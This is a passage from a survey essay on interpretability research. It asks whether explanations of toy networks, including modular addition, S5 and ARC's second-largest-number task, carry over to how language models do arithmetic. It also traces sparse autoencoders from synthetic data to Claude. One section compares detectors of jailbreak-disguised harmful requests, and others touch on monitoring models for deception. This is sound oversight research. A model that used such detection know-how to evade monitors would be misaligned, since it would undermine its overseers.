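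The easiest way to get such a guarantee is to test all 14,400 pairs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should provide a shortcut, so researchers judge it by how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and by how much computation it saves. A proof that saves computation in this way is called compact. Wu and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

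1. Construct an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead over its nearest rival in the ideal network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network. If the real network can reduce this lead by at most 6 points, the answer is safe. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that pair, although the network may still get it right. Anything important that the explanation leaves out makes the possible reduction larger and the guarantee weaker. The proof saves computation by using the structure that the explanation identifies. If Wu and colleagues are right, the lead in the ideal network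 is the same for every pair, so running that network once is enough to establish the lead for all of them.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. Testing every pair of inputs took 2.2 seconds per network on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for 55 of the networks and was essentially zero for the other 45. When the researchers inspected those 45, they found that the weights did not follow the explanation. In some, a direction that should have been the same across neurons varied, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The researchers say they understand only about half of the networks.

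The proof based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. This does not refute Stander and colleagues, whose observations about single neurons held in all 100 networks. Their explanation does not specify many of the weights, and the proof has to assume the worst about those. A better proof from the same explanation might also exist. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only a reason to look for gaps. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from the explanation by Chughtai's team, which left the workings of the neurons as a black box.

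A further result is more troubling for toy research in general, because it shows that an explanation can pass the usual interpretability tests without being right. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by altering the network's activations and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and found effects in the same direction. Nanda's deletion experiments were more specific, because they identified which frequencies the network needed, but they could not show how the network combined them.

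Wu and colleagues could check their work on compact proofs by testing every input, but nobody can do that for a language model, which limits the method. Defenders of toy work can still use compact proofs to find out how much of a supposedly known answer is actually known. In this case the method worked as they would hope, since the researchers tried and failed to prove things about some networks and so discovered that they did not understand them.

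### The second-largest number

ARC asks for something similar in its *AlgZoo* collection, but it wants an estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a guaranteed minimum. Of the collection's four families of tasks, ARC has spent by far the longest on finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 3, 5, 4, the answer is the third position. The network on which ARC failed reads ten numbers one at a time. At each step, it multiplies the current values of its 16 neurons by fixed weights, adds a multiple of the new number to each, and replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns the 16 values into a score for each position. The network has 432 weights in total.

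Testing the network on 1,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points and take roughly 3 million multiplications. A mechanistic estimate, ARC's name for one reasoned from the weights, has to match that precision with the same amount of computation. A very crude mechanistic estimate would be 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. ARC would consider matching random testing on a network of this size a major research breakthrough.

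ARC's stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. Two numbers that agree to within one part in 2,048 count as 11 bits, because this is as unlikely as 11 coin tosses all coming up heads. ARC adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy, then compares the total with the amount of selection that training put into the weights. Without this comparison, a researcher could "explain" a network by listing everything it does.

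ARC's full explanation of the ten-parameter network accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Two pairs of numbers in the network almost match, and ARC worked out the error rate from the size of the mismatch. The 32-parameter network was already too deep for ARC to check case by case in a satisfying way. ARC made progress by finding approximate symmetries in the weights, and its estimate was about as efficient as random testing.

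In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number in the list with one number left out. This is a sensible way to do the task, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. After the network has read 3, 5, 4, one neuron holds about 1, the gap between the largest number, 5, and the most recent, 4. Another makes the same comparison with the 5 left out, and holds about 0. Together, these values show that 5 is the largest number and 4 is the second-largest.

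ARC could explain five of the neurons, but most of the other 11 have many more connections than those five. Even the five follow their descriptions only approximately, and these errors matter more as the descriptions become more complex. Readers who took up ARC's challenge soon described the behaviour of more neurons, in one case fitting four of them closely, but they did so by watching the network run. ARC wanted someone to derive the descriptions from the weights and use them to estimate the network's accuracy.

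ARC's main progress since then has been on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for networks with random weights. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method estimates a network's average output without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling random inputs. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the underlying conjecture, that reasoning from structure can always do at least as well as sampling, might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

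The method has not yet been extended to trained networks. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve the method, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and says existing methods break down as networks get deeper. In June 2026, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced that contestants would work on networks with 32 layers instead of 8. In August, the contestant jamesrahenry reported in *predicting a network without running* that careful sampling was still the best approach at that depth.

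### Did the field leave the lamp too early?

ARC's complaint is nearly the opposite of Casper's. ARC thinks the field moved on too early and neglected the work of fully understanding slightly complex models. It suspects this is partly due to confusion about what counts as an explanation.

The work on modular addition and S5 supports part of this. Researchers published explanations that seemed complete, and others then found important structure they had missed. In S5, only a demanding test showed how much was missing. If the field had insisted on such tests earlier, it would probably have counted fewer cases as solved and understood better how hard the problem was. This also weakens the critics' claim that researchers succeeded because they picked easy tasks. The tasks were easy to state, and networks learned them perfectly, but the explanations often only partly succeeded.

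Researchers may not need to master networks with a few hundred weights before they can understand larger ones, because the number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty. The MLP in Nanda's modular addition network has about 131,000 weights, yet its main frequencies were much easier to find than the workings of ARC's 432-weight network. A network with only 16 neurons may have to use each one for several purposes. A language model has far more neurons, so it may find the second-largest number by a cleaner method that is easier to recognize.

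Symmetry probably matters more. In modular addition, adding 1 to one of the numbers always moves the answer one step around the cycle, so the same reasoning applies at every position. S5 has a similar regularity, which is why Wu and colleagues could check an ideal network with a single run. Finding the second-largest number in a list of ten has much less symmetry, and most of what a language model does has none of this kind to exploit. The famous successes therefore come from an even narrower selection of tasks than critics usually suggest, since those tasks were unusually symmetrical as well as algorithmic.

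ARC's argument also assumes that we want explanations that meet its standard. Anthropic's researchers learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 without understanding the mechanism, and a pragmatist could take ARC's struggle with 432 weights as a good reason to stop trying for full understanding. ARC might not object strongly, because it wants automatic methods for predicting what a network will do, especially how often it will do something rare and dangerous, and it doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for this. Such methods could be useful even if no person could follow the reasoning behind their estimates. But ARC, too, chose its starting problem partly because it is tractable, and it still has to show that methods for random networks will work on trained ones.

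## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Most toy tasks have no counterpart in a large language model, but addition does. Ordinary text contains sums, and language models learn to do them without training designed around arithmetic. Researchers can therefore compare how a language model adds with how toy networks do. This makes addition the fairest available test of whether the toy findings carry over, though probably also an easy one.

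"Transfer" can mean at least three things. A language model might have the same representation as a toy model, for instance by storing numbers as points on circles. It might also use the same algorithm, getting from the numbers to the answer by the same steps. And researchers might be able to explain the language model as completely as the toy model. This last standard is lower than it once looked, because the toy-model explanations had gaps. Still, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies their network needed and that it could do without the rest.

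There was no strong reason to expect language models to use circles for addition, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round like a clock (100 plus 50 is 150, not 37 as it is modulo 113).

### Rough size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. At each layer, they read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the truth, which suggests that the model was approaching the sum gradually rather than recalling it.

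A Fourier transform of the scores for each possible answer revealed strong fast waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with slow ones. For 15 + 93, the slow waves raise the scores of numbers near 108. The wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and the wave of period 10 raises those of numbers ending in 8. The slow waves don't have to be centred exactly on 108. If they were centred on 105, the nearest number ending in 8 would still be 108.

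The researchers then removed the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (last digit, odd or even) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model made the mistakes this account predicts. Without slow waves in the MLPs, it was off by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

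GPT-2-XL therefore uses the same kind of representation as the toy model, but with different periods. The periods in Nanda's network depended on its random starting weights, while those in GPT-2-XL suit numbers written in base 10. The algorithm is only partly the same, because GPT-2-XL also has to estimate the size of the answer. The toy model didn't, since positions on a dial have no size. The explanation of GPT-2-XL is also less complete. It covers what each kind of layer does but doesn't cover how the neurons do it.

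One of their control experiments raises a problem for toy research. Zhou and colleagues trained a second GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums alone, and it reached 94.44% accuracy without any sign of the fast waves. This second network was in effect an algorithmic case study of ordinary addition, and anyone who had reverse-engineered it would have missed much of what the language model does. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text. The useful waves came from that earlier training, and the smaller model only had to learn to use them for addition.

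Later experiments made the contrast less sharp. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained only on addition do develop circles if they have to write the answer in several tokens, because each token is then a sum modulo 1,000. If the whole answer is one token, as in the 2024 experiment, the outcome depends on the optimizer. A seemingly minor design choice could therefore determine whether a toy model of addition gives the right idea of how language models add.

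### A clock or a bag of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the boldest claim of transfer in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the others about 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that these models store a number as a helix, combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 37, for example, is 37 units along the line and at positions 1, 2, 7 and 37 on the four circles, in that order.

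To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and swapped in the activations that the helix formula predicts for a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.21. Swapping in the real activations raised it by 8.34, and using a statistical summary of the same size that assumed nothing about helices raised it by 6.13. The formula therefore captures most of the information about the first number that the model uses.

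Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the helices through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the prompt.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

They called this the clock algorithm, after the method that Nanda found in the toy network. But the clock and the pizza differ in how the network combines *a* and *b*, which happens within the second step. They suspected that the model uses the same trigonometric identities that the toy network was thought to use, but acknowledged that they could not isolate the computation. Their evidence establishes the representation well but the algorithm only in outline, since a clock, a pizza or some other method could produce the same helix. The helix for the sum also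 mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied all four operations of arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the performance. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. One responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, so on 226 − 68 it raised the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Some others responded when the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but many rules together raise the score of the right one. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorization.

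An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall further.

The 91% figure is less complete than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves and counted a neuron as following one if the overlap passed a threshold of 0.6. The rules also did little to explain the model's mistakes. Problems that Llama 3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker for the wrong ones.

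Some of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers looks much like a single hump of a slow wave. A set of circles might therefore look like a bag of rules to someone who examines one neuron at a time. Nikankin and colleagues, however, argued that Fourier features gave only a partial view because many other kinds of rule were involved.

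### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and traced which features led to each answer.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths in Haiku. One combined "near 36" with "near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The second path relied on what the researchers called lookup-table features, in effect a memorized addition table for single digits. When they asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

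The toy network had nothing like this addition table, because the Fourier method applies the same calculation to every pair of numbers. But the table is partly a product of the substitute model, which only approximates Haiku, so the two methods may be more similar than they appear.

The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that posed no addition problem. In a list of references, it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, since each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. They could not have found this reuse in a network trained only on addition, because such a network does no other task.

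Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they called their published cases a "biased sample". Casper had complained that earlier work did not report this kind of success rate.

All four teams found information about the rough size of the answer alongside information about its last digit or remainder, and none found a model carrying digits from column to column as children learn to do. They disagree about which parts of the model add the two numbers. Zhou's team gave attention the main role in getting the last digit right, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention mostly moves numbers about and MLPs do the adding. Since these teams studied different models, both could be right. A difference in models can't explain the dispute between the clock and the bag of heuristics, because both sides examined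 GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to settling the matter. It tests Llama 3.1-8B on questions such as which month is six months after August, which amount to addition modulo 12 in plain English. Researchers already knew that language models arrange the months in a circle. Given the toy result, the natural guess is that Llama rotates around this circle.

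To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. Researchers found this by moving activations from prompts about months into ordinary sums. When they moved the activations for "six months after August", Llama tended to answer 14. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, and would be the same point on a dial of 12, but Llama represented them as 9 and 21. Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum (or, oddly, the sum plus 100), and none produced a month. The same was true of weekdays and hours.

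The circle of weekdays that made Mendel suspect a streetlight effect is real, but Llama does not do the addition on it. Llama also could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, which is the kind of task the toy network performs.

The adding itself does involve circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues traced the adding to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead cut accuracy only to 86%. Most of that drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers had probably missed some neurons with long periods.

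These neurons partly reconcile the clock with the bag of heuristics. Each one follows a simple pattern, as Nikankin's team would expect. For example, one fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But the neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow pointing at the right position on that group's circle. In this model at least, the heuristics seem to be parts of the circle arithmetic, which favours Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how the computation is organized.

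How *a* and *b* combine is still only partly clear, and this step also caused the trouble in the toy network. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, which the neurons in Nanda's network could not do. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each signal, which would give Llama a direct way to form the products in the trigonometric identities. But for ordinary sums, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both signals.

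Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, and they warn that other models may work differently. Their account still comes closest of these studies to being as complete as the toy-model explanations, because it goes down to individual neurons and holds up in deletion tests. It covers only simple sums in one layer of one model.

### Similar circles for different reasons

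Circles in a language model are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same waves appeared in word embeddings that predate large language models, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often.

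Embeddings can contain these waves without letting a simple classifier read a number's last digit. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings. On the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In another test, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping each number's overall frequency. The waves remained, but the classifier fell to chance.

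Fu and colleagues therefore consider it unreliable to infer modular structure from waves alone, and cite Nanda's and Zhou's studies as examples. This criticism is a little harsh, since both teams also deleted waves and measured how much worse the models performed. But it is a good reason to count a representation as "the same" only if the model can use the structure, not merely if a Fourier transform finds it.

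They compare the resemblance to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals such as octopuses and vertebrates developed similar eyes. The toy network has circles because its task is cyclical, while language models have them largely because people count in tens. The resemblance is real, but because its causes differ, it gives less reason to expect the rest of the mechanisms to match.

Adding multi-digit numbers requires carrying, which modular addition does not. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carry into each column before it has written the columns to the right. They found that the model's activations track the carry as a continuous quantity. In 247 + 185 + 261, for example, the tens add up to 18 and the units to 13, which together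 make 1.93 hundreds. The correct carry into the hundreds column is 1.93 rounded down to 1, and the answer is 693. A little noise could push 1.93 past 2, and the model would write 793. Errors clustered near such thresholds, as this account predicts, and the researchers used the account to detect and correct some of them as the model ran.

According to *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on errors in multiplication, Baeumel and colleagues also showed that language models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as a single token. Addition modulo 113 has no columns and nothing to carry, so studying the toy networks doesn't help explain any of this structure.

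### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Before most of this work, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda tried circuit methods on a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It covered only how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it works out which answer is right.

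The researchers chose this multiple-choice task partly because it was algorithmic, like the earlier successes, and they used the six topics on which Chinchilla did especially well. But no small network could have replaced Chinchilla here. The 70-billion-weight model picked the right letter 68% of the time, while a seven-billion-weight version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter. When they transplanted the outputs of these 45 parts from the model's run on one question into its run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter. The existing methods therefore scaled well enough to show where the last stage of the computation happens.

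They focused mainly on "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right label and copy it to the output. Based on induction heads, a mechanism known from smaller models, they had reasonably expected the model to first attach each label to its answer and then look up the answer, but the correct letter heads attended directly to the labels.

It was harder to say what the heads were looking for. The researchers could compress the signals that direct a head's attention to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these encode something like "the third item in a list". They tested the guess by changing the prompts:

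- Different punctuation between the answers, or no introduction, made no significant difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the loss.
- With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about slight changes of format therefore holds for the labels but not for the punctuation. It is fairer to criticize the explanation as incomplete. The researchers left most of the earlier circuit undiscovered, and even in the part they had found, they could not explain why the two components with the most direct influence had much less influence overall.

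Lieberum and colleagues concluded that researchers had become better at finding where information flows than at working out what it means. Two years later, Anthropic applied a tracing method to Haiku that helps with the second problem, since its features often have readable labels. But the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it would not explain why a head attends to C rather than B, which is what Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know about Chinchilla.

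### What partial transfer is worth

The table grades each study by how far its results match the toy networks.

| Study | Same representation? | Same algorithm? | As complete an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, with periods suited to base 10 | Partly, with an added estimate of size | No, only the roles of layers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Yes, plus a straight line | In outline, without the key step | No |
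| Nikankin and colleagues | Partly | No, many separate rules | No, the labels are loose |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Partly | No, a memorized table | No, one prompt at a time |
| Feucht and colleagues | Yes, for the sums | Similar for sums, but not the toy's method for months | Nearly, for one layer |
| Fu and colleagues | Waves in all models, usable in some | Not tested | Not attempted |
| Wen and colleagues | Not for carries | No, the toy has no carries | No |
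| Lieberum and colleagues | No matching toy | Unlike an induction head | No |

A critic can argue from the last column that addition was close to the best case. The task has an exact rule, the researchers knew every right answer, and they knew from the toy result what to look for. Several experiments used only problems the model got right, and most used only numbers short enough to be single tokens. If explanations are still partial under these conditions, it is hard to expect fuller ones for deception, which has no exact rule.

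Partial explanations can still be useful, since one was enough to expose the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. Detecting a dangerous trait might be easier than explaining how a model does addition.

Defenders can point out that the toy work gave later researchers a vocabulary and a specific hypothesis to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the clock algorithm. Feucht's team took its hypothesis about months from the toy networks, and learned how Llama handles them by testing and rejecting it. A precise hypothesis can therefore be more useful than none, even if it is wrong. But researchers may not have needed a toy network to get this far, since a Fourier transform of the number embeddings would have revealed the waves by itself.

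The defence also limits the value of toy results. If a toy result is only a source of guesses, it is not evidence about language models, and researchers still have to do the full investigation on the language model before relying on a guess. Feucht's team had to do that even for a question as close to the toy task as counting months.

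## Did the methods and the researchers carry over?

A toy network can be a good place to develop methods for studying language models even if it is a poor guide to how they add. The best test of this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers took from synthetic data to a commercial model in less than two years. Ten of the steering vectors that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from SAEs. Researchers still disagree about whether SAEs work well enough to be worth the effort.

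### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause was superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would do this. They invented data in which each input was a list of numbers, one for each feature, and trained small networks to compress the list and then rebuild it. One network had only two numbers in which to store five features. When the features were always nonzero, it stored only the two most important. When most features were zero on most inputs, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

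An example shows why this can be worthwhile. The five features point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. To rebuild a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero.

| Active features | Measurements for features 1 to 5 | Rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | Feature 1 at 0.69 |
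| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | Feature 2 at 0.31 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers the right feature at reduced strength. When two are active, the network can be badly wrong, and in this example it outputs a feature that was not active. But if each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 2% of inputs. The network can therefore represent three extra features with occasional errors.

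Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are rare because they believed this was true of real data. Their experiment therefore showed that superposition can happen, but not how much occurs in a language model. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

This was a different kind of toy from the modular addition network. The researchers mostly varied how rare the features were and observed how the network's representation changed, rather than trying to recover an algorithm. They did train some networks on an algorithmic task, computing absolute values, and found superposition there too. The history of SAEs is therefore better evidence for Nanda's advice to build toy models of puzzling phenomena than for solving one algorithmic task after another.

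### From synthetic data to Claude

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions from the activations alone. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt vector **x̂**. Training minimizes

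‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets the penalty for using features. On the pentagon, the point at corner 1 is feature 1 at strength 1. It is also features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. Both rebuild the point exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the simpler one.

In 2022, three researchers at the AI company Conjecture tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find known features in artificial activations. They built the activations from twice as many features as dimensions. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that the SAE found the features, to the researchers' "slight surprise", since it might have rebuilt the data well from the wrong ones. It worked for values of the sparsity weight λ across almost a tenfold range, and with up to eight times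 as many SAE features as true ones. When the researchers moved to a small six-layer language model, the results looked so different that they could not tell whether the SAE had found real features.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a later replication, reports that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic also reproduced the result on artificial data. Bricken then became the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the study that made SAEs popular. The team trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team focused on an SAE with 4,096 features, some of which responded to a single thing, such as Arabic script.

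One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning he could not guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

Toy models influenced this work in two specific ways. Experiments on them showed that a certain adjustable offset, or bias, was important to the SAE's performance. A toy calculation also helped the team to reject a rival plan, which was to train language models that had no superposition in the first place. Imagine one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model knows the answer a quarter of the time and otherwise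 guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two jobs even without superposition. When the team trained models to have very sparse activations, the neurons were indeed still polysemantic. (The sparse models that Gao and colleagues built later have sparse weights instead.)

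Studying the language model also revealed a gap in the toy theory. In larger SAEs, features split into more specific ones. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while the SAE with 4,096 had three. Bricken and colleagues concluded that real features come in clusters with similar effects, and that the network packs them more tightly than the 2022 toy models did.

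*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a large model by applying them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. In 2025, the team studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

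| Year | Studied | Features in the dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Artificial data | Up to 8 times the true number | Recovered the known features |
| 2023 | One-layer language model | 512 to 131,072 | 79% of the MLP's contribution kept with 4,096 features |
| 2024 | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | At least 65% of the variance explained, with fewer than 300 features active per token |
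| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts |

The method therefore carried over from artificial data to commercial models, in the sense that it ran and produced features that people could recognize, but it had limits. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million features in use. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves cautioned that a feature for lying doesn't show that a model lies, because a model also needs to represent lies to understand a story about them.

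### Simpler methods did better

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team explained why they were deprioritizing SAE research. They had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier.

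The team compared SAE-based detectors with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers expected the SAE-based detectors to do better on the new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

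The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could classify the training prompts adequately. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. It did worse than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

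A broader comparison had a similar result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes under difficult conditions, and their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the SAEs did not consistently beat simpler methods. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have made them change direction. They were more concerned that so few people had found tasks where SAEs won, and they suspected the field had invested too much in the method.

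*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested whether SAE features could locate the intermediate steps of a calculation. For example, a model may need to carry a 1 to add 17 and 25, but not to add 30 and 47. To check whether a particular part of the activations holds the carry, researchers copy that part from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If it does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

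The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The "ordinary dimensions" are the individual numbers in an activation vector. A program learned from examples which dimensions and which SAE features to swap.

| Intermediate step | Directions trained for the step | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to an easy science question | 74 | 69 | 55 |
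| Carry in two-digit addition | 52 | 52 | 41 |
| Country of a city | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| Continent of a city | 69 | 64 | 64 |

On average, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions they were meant to improve on. They compare more favorably when only the best layer is counted, where they beat ordinary dimensions on continents by 73 to 69. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs that other teams had trained for general purposes, and better ones might score higher. But a method that is supposed to find a model's real concepts should have had an advantage here.

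### Plausible features from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have the same problem, since many of their methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned computation to explain.

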